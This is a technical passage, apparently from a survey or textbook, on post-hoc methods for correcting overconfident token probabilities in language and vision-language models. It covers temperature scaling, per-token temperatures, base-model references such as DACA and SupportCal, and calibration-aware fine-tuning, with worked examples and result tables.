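Most corrections for overconfident token probabilities change the model's confidence without changing its answers. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number $T$. Other methods predict a separate temperature for every token, use the base model as a reference, or train the tuned model further. All of these methods change the token probabilities. The remedies in earlier sections instead presented the answer as the user's, combined token confidence with stated confidence, or rewarded calibrated statements.

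### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, ideally from the task on which people will use the model. The researcher stores the option logits $z_i$ for each of $N$ questions and looks for the temperature that minimises the average loss on the right options $y_i$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, but only $T$ can change.

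Suppose a model gives its answer 0.95 on a question with two options. The odds are 19 to 1, so the logits differ by $\ln 19 = 2.94$. Dividing by 2.5 leaves a difference of 1.18, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.76. If the model is right on 76% of such questions, the average loss falls from 0.758 to 0.551, and no other temperature would lower it further. The same $T$ has a different effect at each level of confidence:

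| Confidence before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after, T = 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Log probabilities work as well as logits, so the method also works with a commercial model if its interface returns the log probability of every option.

With two options, the fitted temperature satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\,(o_i - q_i) = 0,$$

where $d_i$ is the original logit difference, $q_i$ the corrected confidence and $o_i$ the outcome. Confidence and accuracy then match on average, with the most weight on questions where the model was most confident. The condition doesn't make them match in every bin.

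### A temperature of 2.5 for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, but they also ran a quick experiment on a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

Temperature scaling worked better here than the odds formula for RLHF would suggest, since dividing the logits by a temperature generally can't undo what a reward adds to the difference between them. The result suggests RLHF had sharpened this model's distribution fairly evenly. Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar finding on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

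### What one temperature cannot repair

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every question, and one below 1 raises it on every question. Suppose half of a model's two-option questions are hard and half are easy. The model is overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones:

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after, T = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
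| Easy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The best-fitting temperature, 2.33, reduces overconfidence on hard questions but worsens underconfidence on easy ones, so the ECE falls only from 0.25 to 0.21.

A more flexible conversion doesn't necessarily help. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) lists several alternatives, including isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises. In this example, the best such curve gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, which brings the ECE to 0 but removes all information about which answers are right.

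Temperature scaling also never changes the chosen option, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the order of confidence across questions stays the same too, and so does the AUROC. With more than two, the order can change:

| Probabilities before | Confidence before | Confidence after, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.93, 0.07, 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The first answer starts out ahead but ends up behind, because flattening the distribution raises three small probabilities instead of one.

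A temperature fitted on one task may also fail on another. Xiao, Hou and colleagues fitted temperatures on a mix of general, medical and science questions, then tested them on new questions from the mix and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For OLMo 2 7B, the temperature reduced ECE by 57% on the mix but by only 12% on ARC-Challenge. For Mistral 7B, the reductions were 60% and 25%. For Vicuna 7B, the reduction was larger on ARC-Challenge (74%) than on the mix (58%). Users therefore can't count on a single temperature working across several tests, as it did across three in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

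### A temperature for each token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a correction that needs no labelled questions from the target task. Fitting a single temperature $T$ on ordinary chat data meets that requirement, but it can leave facts overconfident because the words that state them make up only a small part of a reply, and $T$ mostly fits the other words.

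Their method, adaptive temperature scaling, predicts a new temperature at every position:

1. The language model processes the text as usual, and its weights don't change.
2. A small added network, one transformer layer, takes the model's last hidden state (the internal features from which it computes the logits).
3. This network outputs a number $\tau$, and the method multiplies all logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$.

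The added network is trained on Alpaca GPT-4, a dataset of instructions with replies written by GPT-4. When the model's most likely token matches the token in GPT-4's reply, the loss is cross-entropy with weight $1-\alpha$. When it doesn't, the target is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with weight $\alpha$.

The weight largely determines how confident the corrected model becomes. If the top token matches with probability $a$ and the network could choose the whole distribution freely, the best probability for that token would be almost exactly

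$$q = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives $a$. At $a = 0.7$, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives 0.95 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 gives 0.61. The formula is only a guide, because a temperature can't set every probability separately, but it fits the results. Xie and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 improved calibration on MMLU but made it worse on TriviaQA.

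They tested three chat models on tasks unrelated to the training data. The table shows ECE:

| Model and test | No correction | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
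| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

Both the single temperature and the per-token temperatures were fitted on chat data, so the comparison shows which method transfers better, not whether per-token temperatures beat a single temperature fitted on the target task. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of network. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.226 with plain cross-entropy, and to 0.140 when a linear layer replaced the transformer layer.

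The correction is also incomplete. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat was right 32% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.32 would produce a Brier score of 0.218. The corrected model's score was worse, at 0.264, and the other two models also did worse than a constant confidence would have. One possible reason is that the added network learns whether a token matches a reference reply rather than whether a statement is true.

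### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often well calibrated, and running one requires no labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use this to fit a temperature for the tuned model. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the tuned model on the same unlabelled questions.
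2. Keep only the questions on which both prefer the same option.
3. Find the $T$ that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, by minimising the average KL divergence.
4. Apply this $T$ to the tuned model on all questions.

The second step is needed because the base model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose the base model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, while the tuned model gives B 0.95. Alignment would push the tuned model's probability for B towards 0.40. But post-training usually raises accuracy, so B is probably right more than 40% of the time in such cases. With two options, no temperature can bring the preferred option's probability below 0.50, so the best $T$ for this question alone would be infinite.

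With $k$ options, the best $T$ is finite exactly when the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average, as Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *SupportCal*. This corrects the claim by Luo, Wang and colleagues that $T$ becomes infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below $1/k$. For example, if the tuned model's logits are 10, 9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, the tuned model's answer gets less than $1/4$. But the weighted average is 9.2 and the plain average is 4.75, so the best temperature is finite, at about 3. Disagreement can still push the temperature too high, but less drastically than the original argument implies.

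DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. The table shows average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject. The third column is the result of averaging over reordered options, another method that needs no labels:

| Model | No correction | Reordered options | Temperature from labels | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
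| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi 1.5 34B Chat | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

The labelled method was at a disadvantage because each subject has few validation questions. A label identifies only the correct option, while the base model gives a probability for every option. Part of the remaining error is probably noise from calculating ECE on a few hundred questions at a time.

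The reference doesn't have to be the model's own base version. For GPT-4o on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B as the reference, and to about 0.08 with Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. The method also works with P(True), where it reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052.

Luo, Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy above any confidence threshold rises after the correction. Most of this gain probably comes from rejecting more answers. With two options and $T = 2.5$, a corrected confidence of 0.90 corresponds to an original confidence of 0.996, so a user could get the same result by raising the threshold on the original scores.

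One of their tests adds evidence on which stage of post-training does the harm. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B released after each stage and measured ECE on MedMCQA:

| Last stage of training | No correction | DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.252 | 0.060 |

DPO raised ECE by 10 points, while the reinforcement learning that followed hardly changed it. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Vicuna and the DPO models because all three versions come from the same training sequence. It supports the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that DPO can do considerable harm after instruction tuning, and extends it to token confidence.

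### How much weight to give disagreement

Dropping every question on which the tuned and base models disagree can make the temperature too low. Suppose the tuned model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 two-option questions. The base model picks the same answer on 70 of them, with probability 0.76, and the other option on 30, where it gives the tuned model's answer 0.40. Fitting $T$ to only the 70 questions gives a temperature of about 2.5 and a corrected confidence of 0.76. Fitting it to all 100 gives a temperature of about 4.7 and a confidence of 0.65.

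Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how often the tuned model is right when the two disagree. Assume that it is right on 76% of the questions on which they agree:

| Accuracy on disagreements | Overall accuracy | Error, agreements only | Error, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.73 | 0.03 too high | 0.08 too low |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.08 too high | 0.03 too low |

The choice matters because disagreement is common. Luo, Lin and colleagues found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. When they put disagreements back into the fitting at full weight, calibration was best with roughly half of them included and got worse as more were added.

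SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer by the base model's probability for its own top answer, which in the example gives $0.40/0.60 = 0.67$. It then multiplies this by the same ratio averaged over a few other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.6, the question gets a weight of 0.4. The target distribution still comes only from the tuned model's own base model.

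On MedMCQA, SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA for all 12 models, with an average of 0.051 compared with 0.067. On MathQA, SupportCal averaged 0.057 over seven models and DACA averaged 0.078. However, most of the improvement comes from using a base model at all. For Gemma 3 27B on MedMCQA, DACA reduced the ECE from 0.301 to 0.039, while SupportCal reduced it to 0.031 but required running several more models.

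Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, feed the tuned model's reply into the base model and use the average probability that the base model gives to the reply's tokens as the confidence score. This requires no fitted temperature, and the score always refers to the answer that the user received. A second version avoids running the base model each time by training a small network to convert the tuned model's last hidden states into those of the base model. Across five datasets and three model families, they report an average ECE reduction of 42.9% compared with the best competing methods that use no labels.

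### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Temperature scaling can't make a model more accurate, but further training can change both accuracy and confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues start from a model that has finished preference training, because developers often release only this version. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains an adapter on 3,000 labelled multiple-choice questions for five epochs, using cross-entropy loss on the correct answer letter. In effect, this brings back the kind of loss that made the base model calibrated.

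A second version, regularised CFT, aims for higher accuracy. It also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raised accuracy a lot but made the model overconfident again. It therefore adds a penalty for miscalibration, which it recalculates in every round:

1. Sort the questions into bins by the model's highest option probability.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin.
3. Build a target distribution for each question in which the highest probability equals the accuracy of its bin.
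4. Train on the cross-entropy loss plus the squared difference between the model's probabilities and this target.

The table compares both versions with temperature scaling. "Mix" means new questions from the three datasets used for training, and "ARC" is ARC-Challenge, which the training didn't include:

| Model and test | ECE, original | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, regularised | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, regularised |
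|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, mix | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, ARC | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B, mix | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| Vicuna 7B, ARC | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B, mix | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 | 66% | 71% | 71% |
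| Mistral 7B, mix | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 | 76% | 79% | 78% |

On the mix, CFT calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did. On ARC, it was much better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, about the same for Tulu and slightly worse for Vicuna. It also raised accuracy in every case. The quality of the models' ordinary replies hardly changed. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares each reply with one from a stronger model, the win rate changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

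Regularised CFT gained 17 to 23 points of accuracy on the mix, but on ARC's school science questions it was at most slightly more accurate than plain CFT. It seems unlikely that 3,000 questions could teach a model so much about other questions from the same datasets and so little about school science. Overlap between the training and test questions is one possible explanation.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues interpret the difference between the two versions with a theory. They define a threshold $a^*$ as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, given current architectures and training methods. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above the threshold is the non-calibratable regime, where a model's ECE can't reach zero and there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Unless it is badly trained,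 a calibratable model with accuracy $a$ should have an ECE of at most $2(a^* - a)$. For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 55% accuracy should have an ECE of 0.10 or less.

The distinction doesn't hold as a mathematical limit, because a model that is right 83% of the time can always reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.83. If a model could represent any distribution, as the paper assumes when deriving its bounds, the threshold would be 100% and no model could exceed it. The distinction is more useful as a description of fine-tuning. Moderate training on the answers improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training further for accuracy brought back overconfidence. The paper gives no way to calculate the threshold in advance, so a developer can find out which regime applies only by measuring calibration during training.

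### Tests on vision-language models

Adaptive temperature scaling, DACA, SupportCal and CFT were tested on text. Most of the direct evidence for vision-language models comes from temperature scaling. Chen and colleagues applied it to models from their comparison on MMBench and found it highly effective, especially for models with poor initial calibration. They show the gains in a chart but give no numbers in the text.

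They also searched for better prompt endings. They used GPT-3.5 to generate variations on "Answer:", such as "This answer might be:", and kept those with good accuracy and low ECE. Combining the best ending with temperature scaling improved calibration further in some cases.

The uncorrected results suggest that a temperature fitted on one visual task would transfer badly to another. On BilbaoQA2, a set of questions about images, Qwen-VL-Chat's mean confidence was 60% and its accuracy was 68%, so it would need a temperature below 1. On questions about the habits of organisms, its mean confidence was 89% and its accuracy was 74%, so it would need a temperature above 1. Applying either task's temperature to the other would make calibration worse.

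The same problem is more extreme in a more recent model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it had a mean confidence of 0.999 but an accuracy of only 55.6% on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a benchmark of open questions about photos. On a second test, based on the COCO photo collection, it was almost equally confident and 91.1% accurate. If each answer is treated as a choice between two options, lowering a confidence of 0.999 to match the accuracy takes a temperature of about 31 for VQAv2 but only about 3 for COCO. Using the VQAv2 temperature on COCO would raise the ECE from 0.087 to roughly 0.36.

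The paper concludes that this confidence carries no information for filtering answers. That is true for any ordinary threshold, but temperature scaling would spread out values such as 0.9999 and 0.99. Only an AUROC calculated from the unrounded scores could show whether answers with higher scores are right more often.

Damage to the images can have the same effect as a change of task. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50 on undamaged food photos and applied it unchanged to damaged ones. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on the undamaged photos and by similar amounts in most other conditions, but it rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest photos. These results are consistent with the model's stated confidence, which was close to 0.90 in every condition. A temperature of 0.50 raises 0.90 to 0.99, which matches the model's 99% accuracy on the undamaged photos but is far above its 22% accuracy on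 the darkest ones.

For newer vision-language models, there is stronger evidence for improving calibration with rewards during training than for correcting confidence afterwards. With VL-Calibration, Xiao, Xu and Gan reached an ECE of 0.082 on Qwen3-VL 30B and 0.103 on InternVL3.5 4B, but these figures are for the models' stated confidence, not their token probabilities. It is not yet known whether a per-token temperature or a base-model reference would correct these models' token confidence.

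### CLIP-type models

Test-time prompt tuning can make CLIP-type models overconfident while they are in use. It adjusts the text prompt for each image to make the model's average prediction over altered copies of the image more certain, whether or not that prediction is right. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, found that it raised average accuracy on 11 image datasets from 64.0% to 65.2% but also raised ECE from 0.043 to 0.113. Their correction, which needs no labels, fits a temperature for each image that brings the adapted model's confidence on the altered copies as close as possible to that of the original CLIP model. This lowered average ECE to 0.043 and left accuracy at 65.2%. Several earlier methods also reached a low ECE, but they changed the tuning itself and lost most of the gain in accuracy. As with DACA, the correction depends on the original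 model being well calibrated on the images in question.
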